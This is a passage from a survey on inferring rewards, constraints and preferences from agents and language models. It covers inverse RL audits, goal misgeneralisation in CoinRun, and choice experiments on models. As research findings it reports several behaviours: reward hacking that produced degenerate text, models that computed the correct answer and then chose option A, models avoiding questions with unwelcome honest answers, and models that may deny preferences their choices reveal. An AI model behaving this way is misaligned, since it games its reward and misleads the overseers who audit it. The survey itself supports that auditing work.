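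A constraint removes some runs from the set of possible ones, which makes the remaining runs more probable. For example, a robot might be able to cross the lawn with no penalty or take a detour with a penalty of 4. Without a constraint, the probability that it takes the detour is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2%. If crossing is banned, the probability is 100%. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm finds the constraint that most increases the probability of the observed runs, adds it, and looks for the next one. They tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people moving around an obstacle.

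The agent in this model is noisy, so an observer can distinguish a small penalty from a ban even when the detour lowers reward by 4. A robot with a penalty of 5 for crossing takes the detour about 73% of the time, so it has only about a 4% chance of taking it ten times in a row. With a penalty of 20, it would almost never cross. A ban makes the detour certain, and no finite penalty can make it more probable. So if the robot never crosses, a comparison based only on how probable each hypothesis makes that behaviour will favour the ban, even when the truth is a large penalty.

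The same reasoning favours inferring a ban on everything the robot hasn't done, since ruling out any unused path makes the used ones more probable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that counteracts this by penalising larger constraint sets. The observer sets the strength of the penalty, so the number of bans the algorithm finds depends partly on that choice.

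Newer methods represent the constraint with a neural network. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) alternates between training a policy and a constraint. The policy maximises the known reward under the current constraint. The constraint is a classifier that learns to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. In the lawn example, the first policy would cut across the grass, the classifier would learn that only the policy goes there, and the next policy would avoid it. If there were also a pond far from every useful route, neither the policy nor the expert would go near it, so the classifier would not learn whether the expert avoids ponds.

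These methods depend on knowing the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that several combinations of rewards and constraints may account for the same demonstrations, so researchers usually assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. When the reward is known, constraints can be easier to identify than a full reward function, because a ban is a yes-or-no fact about a state while a reward is a number. When the reward is unknown, as it is for an auditor trying to find out what an AI system values, adding constraints only makes the model more flexible, because each avoided state can be explained by either a low reward or a ban.

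### Whether a penalty is good enough

Many of these algorithms solve three nested problems. They search for a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour, a multiplier that makes the cost large enough to deter violations, and the best policy given both. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the multiplier is unnecessary if the algorithm can make the costs arbitrarily large. For example, giving lawn-crossing a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as giving it a cost of 5 and no multiplier. For a broad class of cost functions, constraint inference then becomes ordinary IRL in which the known reward is held fixed and the algorithm learns a penalty.

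Tests on five simulated robots, including a walker and a swimmer, compared ordinary IRL with an established constraint method. Most of the tests limited how far the robot could move in one direction. Ordinary IRL broke the constraints less often, by a statistically significant margin on most measures, and usually earned at least as much reward before its first violation. With a few changes to stabilise training, it did significantly better than the constraint method on nearly every measure of both reward and violations.

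Hugessen and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the constraint. Both methods had violation rates close to zero. IRL earned more reward, though the difference was significant only at 20%. The results varied a lot between training runs, and the two methods trained the policy with different algorithms, so they don't claim that IRL is always better.

These tests measure whether a robot trained with the learned penalty behaves well in the environment where the experts gave their demonstrations, but not whether the penalty will work elsewhere. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning a correction to the reward takes fewer samples than inferring constraints, but finds that the corrected reward may not keep an agent safe in a new environment. Transferring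 the constraint itself reduces this problem. In the lawn example, a robot trained with a penalty of 5 stays off the grass while detours cost at most 4, but crosses it in a park where the detour costs 7.

Hugessen and colleagues answer that a penalty learned by IRL can also be transferred as a constraint. An engineer would keep the information that crossing is penalized and increase the penalty in the new park until the robot stops crossing. The two papers are compatible because the danger comes from keeping the penalty's size fixed, not from using IRL to learn it.

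For an engineer who wants a safe robot, treating the penalty as a ban is sensible, because the worst result is an unnecessary detour. That reason doesn't help someone who wants to predict what the original robot would do. If that robot really had a penalty of 5, it would cross in the new park, and an observer who treated the penalty as a ban would predict the opposite. Neither algorithm can distinguish a penalty of 5 from a ban using only detours that cost 4 or less.

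### Tasks with an order

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key before it goes to a door. From a junction, the key is to the left and the door is to the right. The robot turns left, picks up the key, returns to the junction and turns right. A reward that depends only on the robot's position and action can't explain why it turns different ways at the same junction, unless both turns are equally good under that reward.

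A reward machine still gives one number per step, but it tracks progress with a set of nodes, each standing for a stage of the task. Events move the machine from one node to another. Here it needs three nodes: no key, has key, and finished. Picking up the key moves it from "no key" to "has key". Reaching the door then earns a reward of 1 and moves it to "finished", whereas reaching the door without the key earns nothing.

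Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer such a machine without seeing the rewards or the current node. Their algorithm needs a model of the environment, labels that say which event occurs in each state, and an upper limit on the number of nodes. It also needs the probability of each action after every possible history up to a certain length. It assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

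The algorithm searches for pairs of histories that end in the same state but are followed by different behaviour. In the example, the robot usually turns left at the junction if it hasn't been to the key and right if it has, so these two histories must lead to different nodes. Each pair becomes a logical condition, and a standard solver searches for a machine that satisfies them all. It starts with one node and adds more until it succeeds. Ordinary IRL then finds rewards for the machine's transitions.

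Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length S × u² are long enough to reveal any disagreement between the true machine and a learned one, where S is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of nodes in each machine. If the two machines run side by side, the situation at any moment consists of the environment's state and a node in each machine, so there are at most S × u² situations. A longer history must repeat one, and cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same situation, so longer histories reveal no further disagreements.

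In one test, a simulated agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 squares. The formula gives a history length of 16 × 4² = 256, but a length of six was enough. The solver found six machines, which differed from the true one only in the names of their nodes. The algorithm also recovered the true machine when a hallway separated the rooms, and when the task was to stack three blocks in a series of arrangements.

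In another block-stacking task, the agent had to reach two arrangements in order while avoiding a third. If it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passed through the bad arrangement, it received a single reward of 0.2 and then nothing. In either case, nothing it did afterwards affected its reward, so it acted at random. The solver found more than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes that fit the agent's behaviour. The smallest had three nodes instead of the true four, because the agent behaved the same way after success and failure, so one node could represent both.

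The guarantee therefore covers the agent's behaviour but not the structure of its task. The learned machine produces the same policy as the true one in the environment where the observer watched the agent, just as an ordinary inferred reward does. Choosing the smallest machine gives a unique answer more often, but here that answer was simpler than the true machine.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay drop the assumption that someone has labelled the events. Their algorithm learns both the reward machine and which states count as the same event. The same limit on history length applies. The algorithm can also query extensions of particular runs, so it needs less data. Working without labels makes the method easier to apply to an unfamiliar system, but the observer then has to work out what the learned events mean.

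The need for many histories remains a serious obstacle. An agent with a bonus for unpredictability eventually tries everything, so the observer sees what it does after reaching the door without the key. A competent robot that always fetches the key first would never show this. Its behaviour would fit a machine that records whether the robot has fetched the key, but also one that records only whether the robot has been to the junction before. An experimenter could distinguish the two machines by giving the robot the key at the start.

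Temporal logic is another way to describe an ordered task. A formula can specify that the robot eventually reaches the door, but not before it has the key. The formula is either true or false of a whole run, so it doesn't show how the robot would choose between two runs that both satisfy it. Shehab and colleagues note that inferring such formulas from runs labelled as satisfying or violating them can require a large data set, and that researchers often restrict the search to formulas of a certain form.

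The restriction matters most when every example is a success. A formula that is true of every possible run then fits perfectly, much as a reward of zero fits any perfect maximiser. So does a formula that lists the observed runs and excludes all others. Finding a formula is difficult even with good data. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) cites a proof that learning temporal properties is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *ILCL* (2025) combines the two lines of research by learning constraints in temporal logic from demonstrations.

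With either representation, the inferred order might come from the environment and not from what the agent values. If a door is locked, a robot that cares only about getting through it will fetch the key first. An observer whose model leaves out the lock could infer that the robot follows a rule to fetch the key before going through the door, and that rule would perfectly predict what the robot does. Unlocking the door would test this inference, because a robot that wanted only to get through would stop fetching the key.

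## Language models and other systems with a known training objective

Experimenters can choose a language model's training reward, train the model on it, and test whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers that reward from the model's text, even though nobody programs the model's decision rule. Most of this research has used one objective, making the model's output less toxic.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, standing in for human judgement, scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the detoxification experiments, a toxicity classifier provides the score. The observer then gives the same prompts to the original and detoxified models and looks for a reward that favours the detoxified model's responses.

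Two of the three main studies explicitly treat a whole response as a single action. This leaves no later steps to consider, so inferring the reward requires no discount factor or transition probabilities and avoids many of the ambiguities that affect agents acting over time.

### Separating toxic from non-toxic text

Joselowitz and colleagues worked with two small open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Inside such a model, each text o becomes a long list of numbers h(o), called its hidden representation. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of these numbers,

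R(o) = w · h(o) + b,

and the algorithm adjusts only the weights w and the constant b.

It uses the maximum-margin method, which looks for weights w that put the preferred text in each pair as far ahead of the other as possible. If the preferred text leads by x, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrongly ranked pair adds twice as much to the loss as a correctly ranked pair with the same gap subtracts. The rankings don't determine the constant b or the scale of w.

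Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered reward on 500 new sentences, half of them toxic. It classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, slightly better than the original reward did. But a perfect copy of the original reward would have made the same mistakes. The test therefore measures how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, which it can do well without being the reward that trained the model.

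They also used the recovered reward to detoxify the original models again. On a set of provocative prompts, the smaller model's probability of toxic output was 12.4% before detoxification, 6.7% after training with the original reward and 6.2% after training with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original reward had barely reduced that model's toxicity.

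Many different rewards passed these tests. Each of 60 rounds of fitting produced a slightly different reward for the smaller model, and Joselowitz and colleagues examined eight that classified text about equally well. Some gave toxic text very low scores, while others gave non-toxic text very high ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose whichever reward suits the task. That is reasonable if the goal is to train another model, but an auditor learns nothing more about the audited model by picking one of the eight.

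A more serious limitation is that the experimenters' knowledge of the objective shaped the data. The algorithm compared non-toxic text with toxic text, so toxicity was the most obvious difference to find. For a model whose objective is unknown, Joselowitz and colleagues recommend choosing prompts that bring out the property of interest, but an auditor has to guess what that property is.

### Giving more weight to hard cases

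Most pairs in such a data set are easy. If one response is polite and the other is full of insults and swear words, a reward that penalises only insults ranks them correctly, and so does one that penalises only swearing. A harder pair contrasts a friendly response that contains a swear word with an insult that contains none, and only the reward that penalises insults ranks it correctly.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) builds a method around pairs like the second one. It treats a pair as a failure if the current reward ranks the two texts wrongly or gives them nearly equal scores. The reward is the sum of a base part, which learns from all pairs, and a correction, which learns only from failures and must separate the two texts in each by a wider margin. One version of the algorithm uses its own scores to find failures, starting with the worst 20% of pairs and reducing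 that share to zero. Another uses toxicity labels to find texts that the reward scores wrongly.

Patel and colleagues prove that these extra requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. They conclude that the distance from the true reward can't increase, but this doesn't follow. Removing candidates can't increase the largest distance, but it can raise the average by removing candidates close to the true reward. It can even remove the true reward, for instance if the detoxified model happened to produce the more toxic response in some pair.

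They tested the method on 20,000 pairs from each of several small models. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The last column gives a STARC distance computed from the scores of individual texts. A distance of 0 means the recovered and true scores agree up to shift and scale, and 2 means they are exact opposites.

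| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from own scores | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The two versions that classify best are also the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that learning from failures without labels reduced the distance by up to 24%, but their table shows it increasing by 24%, from 0.686 to 0.850. This is probably because the method forces apart the scores of nearly tied texts. If the true reward scores two texts almost equally, a wide gap between them is an error, even though it may help to separate toxic texts from non-toxic ones. With labels, the method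 can focus on real mistakes, and the distance falls.

The method classified comments substantially better than ordinary IRL. On 10,000 new comments, it correctly classified 1,001 that ordinary IRL got wrong and misclassified 457 that ordinary IRL got right. Retraining another small model with the recovered reward lowered its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% using the reward from ordinary IRL and 4% using the true reward. The method's reward is therefore more useful for detoxifying models, but only the versions that used labels came closer to the reward that had trained the original model.

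### An audit in three stages

In its first stage, *The Alignment Auditor* infers its probability distribution over rewards. It starts by assuming that every weight is probably close to zero. It also assumes that the detoxified model's response is more likely to be the preferred one the more its reward exceeds the other response's, with the same exponential odds as in Boltzmann rationality. Weights that make the observed pairs likely then gain probability. The average reward under the resulting distribution ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion.

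The second stage checks how uncertain the distribution is. The algorithm receives the data in five batches and uses its conclusions from each batch as the starting point for the next. *The Alignment Auditor* measures the remaining uncertainty with the logarithm of a quantity that shrinks as the distribution narrows. The logarithm fell from −196 after one batch to −897 after five, although the accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). The paper takes the narrowing as evidence that the true objective has become easier to identify.

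The narrowing could also come from a shortcut in the calculation that treats the weights as independent. Suppose insults and capital letters always appear together, and the data determine the sum of their two weights to within 0.1 but not how to divide it between them. If each weight had an initial uncertainty of about 1, an exact calculation would leave each with an uncertainty of about 0.7. A calculation that treats them as independent gives about 0.1, because it measures how far one weight could move while the other stays fixed. The next batch starts from this understated uncertainty and reduces it further, so a narrow distribution doesn't show that the ambiguity has gone.

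A more direct check inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether the distribution became less certain about the responses. The variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected responses from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored only 0.55 to 0.58. The variance also closely tracked a text's distance from the training data. Part of this relationship is automatic, because unusually large features in a weighted sum produce a large variance. An auditor can still use high variance as a warning that a text is unlike anything used in the fitting.

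In the third stage, the auditor trains the original model on the recovered reward. The reward from the first batch led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later batches produced fluent responses and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward had. Retraining exposed a fault that was barely visible in the accuracy on pairs. An AI system optimising a reward will find texts that score well for bad reasons, and a fixed set of test pairs may contain none of them.

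The same procedure was less accurate on helpfulness, a broader objective, ranking 72.5% of pairs correctly with the smaller Llama model and 72.9% with the larger one. *The Alignment Auditor* acknowledges that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour.

### A reward that exists by construction

For some language models, one can write down a scalar reward without fitting anything. RLHF normally penalises a model for drifting away from the model it started as, which is called the reference model. If training maximises the average reward minus β times this drift, the best possible policy is

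π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Boltzmann-rational agent that starts from the reference model's habits. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

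The last term depends only on the prompt, and the rest is called the implicit reward. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives a polite and a rude answer with probability 0.5 each. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the implicit rewards are log 1.6 = 0.47 and log 0.4 = −0.92. The polite answer's reward is therefore 1.39 higher than the rude one's. But the full rewards could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100, so the implicit rewards don't show whether the model would rather get this prompt or another.

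In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this relationship to audit models. They train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also includes several of the original model's responses to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels because the prompt is the same for every response. In tests where the true reward encouraged faults such as needless length or excessive refusals, the recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. Models trained on the recovered rewards also won about half of their comparisons with the models under audit. Beigi and colleagues say that their method needs only a reward that explains how training changed the model's behaviour, and they don't claim to recover the exact training reward.

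Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, uses the implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. Given pairs of better and worse responses, it adjusts the language model until the better ones have higher implicit rewards. *GIFT* (2025) points out that this works only with pairs, because nobody can compute Z(x) for a single response.

Potential shaping matters again when we infer rewards for individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole responses. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that when a model learns from examples of good responses, the logarithm of each token's probability equals its task reward plus a shaping term. A high log-probability for one token may therefore reflect what the token leads to, like the bonus for entering the corridor.

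An implicit reward, like the reward function that fits the bottle cap, is not evidence of a goal, because anyone can calculate one from any two language models that give probabilities to the same responses. The calculation compares the trained model with a reference model, so the implicit reward describes what training changed and leaves out whatever the model already tended to do.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

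An implicit reward is useful beyond its training data only if it scores new responses sensibly. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a weighted sum of the hidden representation. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same pairs with the same loss.

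In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the others disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank the original responses perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

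They trace this to how each kind of reward learns. Training an explicit reward on one response raises the scores of others with similar hidden representations, which usually have similar meanings. An implicit reward rises when the response's tokens become more probable. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer leaves less probability for "Sure". The reward for a response with the same meaning can therefore fall.

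The gap was smaller on ordinary data. After training on a large collection of rated chat responses, explicit rewards ranked 75.2% of new pairs correctly and implicit rewards 64.6%. When the responses were paraphrased or translated, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. But on maths and code, which were unlike the training data, implicit rewards did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. In another comparison, *RMGAP* (2026) reports an average of 55.4% for the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO and 68.0% for an explicit reward model of the same size, though the two models were trained differently.

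A model can evidently recognise good responses without being able to write them. This counts against another explanation, that the task is harder for an implicit reward because the same model must both produce and recognise good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward did, although the model behind it never produced a correct route.

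These scores measure agreement with the preferences in the data, so an implicit reward with a low score can still describe the model well. If training has made "Yes" more likely and "Sure" less likely, the implicit reward correctly reflects that. An explicit reward fitted to the model's output might give both words a high score, because weighted sums of hidden representations generalise that way. It would then match what people want more closely than the implicit reward does, but describe the model's behaviour less accurately. An auditor who finds that a recovered reward handles paraphrases well should check that the model does too.

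### The coin and the end of the level

So far, success has mostly meant matching the training reward or reproducing its effects, but a model may have learned to pursue something else. The best-known demonstration comes from the video game CoinRun. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and others recount that when the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end. The agents could still play the game well, but they had learned to reach the place where the coin used to be.

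*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation as pursuing a different goal in new conditions while keeping the abilities learned in training. It proves that this can occur whenever the training environment doesn't distinguish between the two goals. Scoring an agent on the goal it may have learned by mistake can help distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this with simulated mice that learned to find cheese in a corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, mice that missed it still scored highly on a reward for reaching the corner, even though that reward wasn't used to train them.

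CoinRun shows why matching the training reward can be the wrong test. An observer who saw only the training levels could infer a reward for collecting coins. This would match the training reward exactly, a perfect result by the standard of the detoxification experiments, but it would mispredict the agent's behavior once the coin moved. A reward for reaching the end of the level would predict that behavior correctly, even though it doesn't match the training reward.

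Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a similar effect in language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by rewarding them for choosing the correct option, which was always A. A model therefore earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or simply picked A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems in which the position of the correct answer was shuffled.

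An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions it answered with A rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. All the models had the same training reward and the same questions, so knowing that reward exactly would not have revealed which of them had learned to pick A.

Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did this in 19% of cases according to a check that compared the last number in its reasoning with the correct one, and in 66% according to another language model acting as judge. The true frequency is therefore uncertain, but both rates were close to zero or much lower after training with shuffled answers. Neither a reward for correctness nor a reward for picking A would predict both this model's reasoning and its choice. One could add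 the two rewards together, but it seems more natural to say that the model kept an old skill and acquired a new habit, especially as the training never rewarded good reasoning.

The habit also affected questions that had nothing to do with maths. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work, 50 times each. After the biased training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. An observer who had seen only the first arrangement might have inferred that the model wanted to do harm. Swapping the options ruled that out. This was a single prompt, but it shows how easily an observer can infer a reward for the wrong feature.

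Further training with shuffled answers removed the habit of picking A in only some models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still picked A for about 84% of general knowledge questions in two of its three training runs.

### Objectives that suit a single number

Detoxification is close to the best case for inferring a scalar reward. A single classifier assigned the training score, so a scalar reward that expressed the objective was certain to exist. The experimenters knew what the score measured and chose prompts on which it made a difference. Here, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has repeatedly recovered a reward that ranks text by toxicity and can replace the original score in training. A developer who suspects a particular fault, such as a preference for long answers, has good reason to try IRL.

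These results give much less support to using a single reward for a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless at once. Such a model might trade these aims off at fixed rates, treat some as constraints or rank them differently in different situations. The detoxification experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a heavy penalty on toxicity and a ban on it favour the same response in almost every pair. *The Alignment Auditor* leaves objectives with several parts to future work, as do Patel and colleagues, who also defer work on models with more than 70 billion parameters.

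A harder test would hide the training objective from whoever runs the inference and include some models with more than one objective. It would also score each recovered reward on prompts where the training reward and its likely substitutes differ. Moving the coin in CoinRun created this kind of difference.

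## Choice experiments that test whether one ranking fits a language model

Outside controlled experiments, nobody knows a language model's true objective, so researchers can't check an inferred reward against it. They can still test whether giving each option a single score could explain the model's choices. If a model prefers joke A to joke B and joke B to joke C, single scores imply that it should also prefer A to C, and researchers can test this by asking it to choose between those two.

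In most of these experiments, the experimenter forces a choice by describing two options and telling the model to answer with the label of the one it prefers. The experimenter asks many times to measure how often the model picks each option.

### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option x a score u(x) and sets the probability of choosing x over y to

exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))).

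This is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options. Suppose a language model picks a kayak over a parrot 73% of the time, and picks the parrot over $10 just as often. Each result implies a score difference of 1, so the kayak must score 2 more than the $10. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the kayak 88% of the time when the alternative is $10. If it does so only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

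The test gets harder to pass as the number of options grows. With 50 options, 49 differences in score have to account for the choices in all 1,225 pairs. A good fit is therefore informative, unlike fitting a reward function to a bottle cap.

A Thurstonian model assumes that each option's score varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The option with the higher score at that moment wins, so the probability of choosing x over y is

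Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If every option has its own σ, choices that involve a vaguely described option can be erratic while the others stay predictable. The Bradley–Terry model gives every option the same amount of noise.

### Choices between states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers of 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and showed the options in both orders. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes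 with close scores and few comparisons so far.

The fitted scores predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of options formed cycles. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

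That is a large difference, but consistency is easier when the outcomes vary so much. Almost any sensible respondent would rank an asteroid strike, $10 and a fully furnished apartment in New York in the same order. A low rate of cycles across such outcomes is weaker evidence that choices between options of similar value are consistent, although the algorithm did search for close pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful, beyond their order. They asked models to compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes. Expected utility theory requires a lottery's score to equal the average score of its possible results, weighted by probability. Larger models came closer to this, including when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example in comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by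 particular candidates.

Another experiment used 20 brief scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings, such as working hard or not and then getting a promotion or not. In larger models, the score of each starting point was close to the value calculated from the endings' scores and probabilities. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work reduced the chance of promotion, the match disappeared. A model's score for working hard therefore seems to include the outcomes it associates with hard work, so reading these scores as a list of ultimate goals would confuse means with ends.

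When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later, a hyperbolic discount curve fitted its choices closely and an exponential one fitted poorly. The standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume exponential discounting, so this is some evidence that they would give wrong results for such a model.

The best-known results are exchange rates between goods. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U = a ln N + b to the scores of different quantities N, then calculated which quantities of two goods had equal scores. The curves imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers say the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

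Estimating an exchange rate requires far more accurate scores than ranking outcomes does. If two goods have curves with the same slope a, the natural logarithm of their exchange rate is the difference between their b values divided by a. With a slope of 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, and 0.32 gives five to one. An error of 0.14 in the scores may not change the ranking of outcomes, but here it halves the exchange rate.

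### Choices that models carry out

These are elicited preferences, because the model's answer has no consequences for it. People's stated preferences often differ from what they do, and the same could be true of language models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then carry out the chosen one.

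In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose between a task with a given number of items and the same task with twice as many. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The researchers compared choices at equal output lengths, so that a general preference for writing less would affect both kinds of task equally. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones.

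This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with a capability index was 0.83. Among nine that don't reason first, the correlation was 0.58, which was not statistically significant. Training rewards models for doing tedious work, so Wang and colleagues doubt that developers intended this preference.

A second experiment offered pairs of questions, most of them from Quora. The researchers expressed preferences in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With other features held constant, a question lost 310 points, which means odds of about six to one against it, if an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome to the person asking. Questions that allowed a very helpful answer gained 204 points, and those with a high risk of harm lost 120.

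Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy, since the model avoids choosing between flattery and honesty by answering something else. The name implies a motive that the data don't establish. The models labelled the questions and agreed only moderately about the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that an unlabelled feature could explain the choices. For example, a model that avoided emotionally difficult conversations might show the same pattern without any wish to please, although the models tended to prefer questions with a distressed tone.

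The third experiment used professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark. Models tended to prefer scientific and technical work to real estate. They agreed with one another less than they had about the questions. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for industry sectors, compared with 0.79 for categories of question.

More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles on the Quora questions. But the researchers sorted 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and compared questions only within a group, so no choice could contradict the order that the fitted scale gives to questions from different groups. The fitting method places all 200 on one scale by assuming that scores are not too far from zero.

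### Preferences for a position

Many models also favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by adding a number α to the score of the option shown first. For Llama 3.3 70B on the professional tasks, α was 964 Elo points, so if two tasks had equal scores, it would pick the first with odds of 257 to one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second option. The bias on these tasks averaged 101 points in models that reason before answering and 417 in the others.

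Position bias can create cycles without any conflict between values. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenter randomizes the order, the winner of each pair is random, and about a quarter of triples will form cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles on the Quora questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. On the professional tasks it was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the apparent increase in coherence among more capable models may therefore reflect weaker position bias.

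Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. They average the choices over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option is counted as evenly split, and find that the scores then predict new choices better. Wang and colleagues prefer to count cycles caused by position as real incoherence, because the model's choices are inconsistent whatever the reason.

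The better prediction shows that averaging removes something irrelevant to the ranking, but not that the model is indifferent between the options. If position only broke ties, it should affect only close choices, whereas a strong habit of choosing by position would also override clear preferences. Llama's bias of 964 points fits either a habit that overrides preferences of several hundred points or very weak preferences among professional tasks. Either way, position bias is a small problem for scalar models because one extra number can describe it.

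### A stricter test of the single scale

Avoiding cycles is a fairly weak requirement. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as either the gap between A and B or the gap between B and C. If the noise is also the same for every option, the model must choose A over C at least as often as it chooses either A over B or B over C. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time violates it, even though its choices contain no cycle.

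*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this condition on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50, judging which joke was funnier, which person should be sacrificed to a runaway car, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

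They ranked the items in each set by their average rate of being chosen. For every triple, they measured how far the rate for the outer pair fell below what strong stochastic transitivity requires, then averaged these shortfalls. Some shortfall is inevitable in a limited sample. To estimate how much to expect, they fitted a rising curve that converts the difference between two items' average rates into a probability of choosing one over the other, and generated 1,000 artificial data sets from it. In nearly every case, the models' real choices had a larger average shortfall than these data sets.

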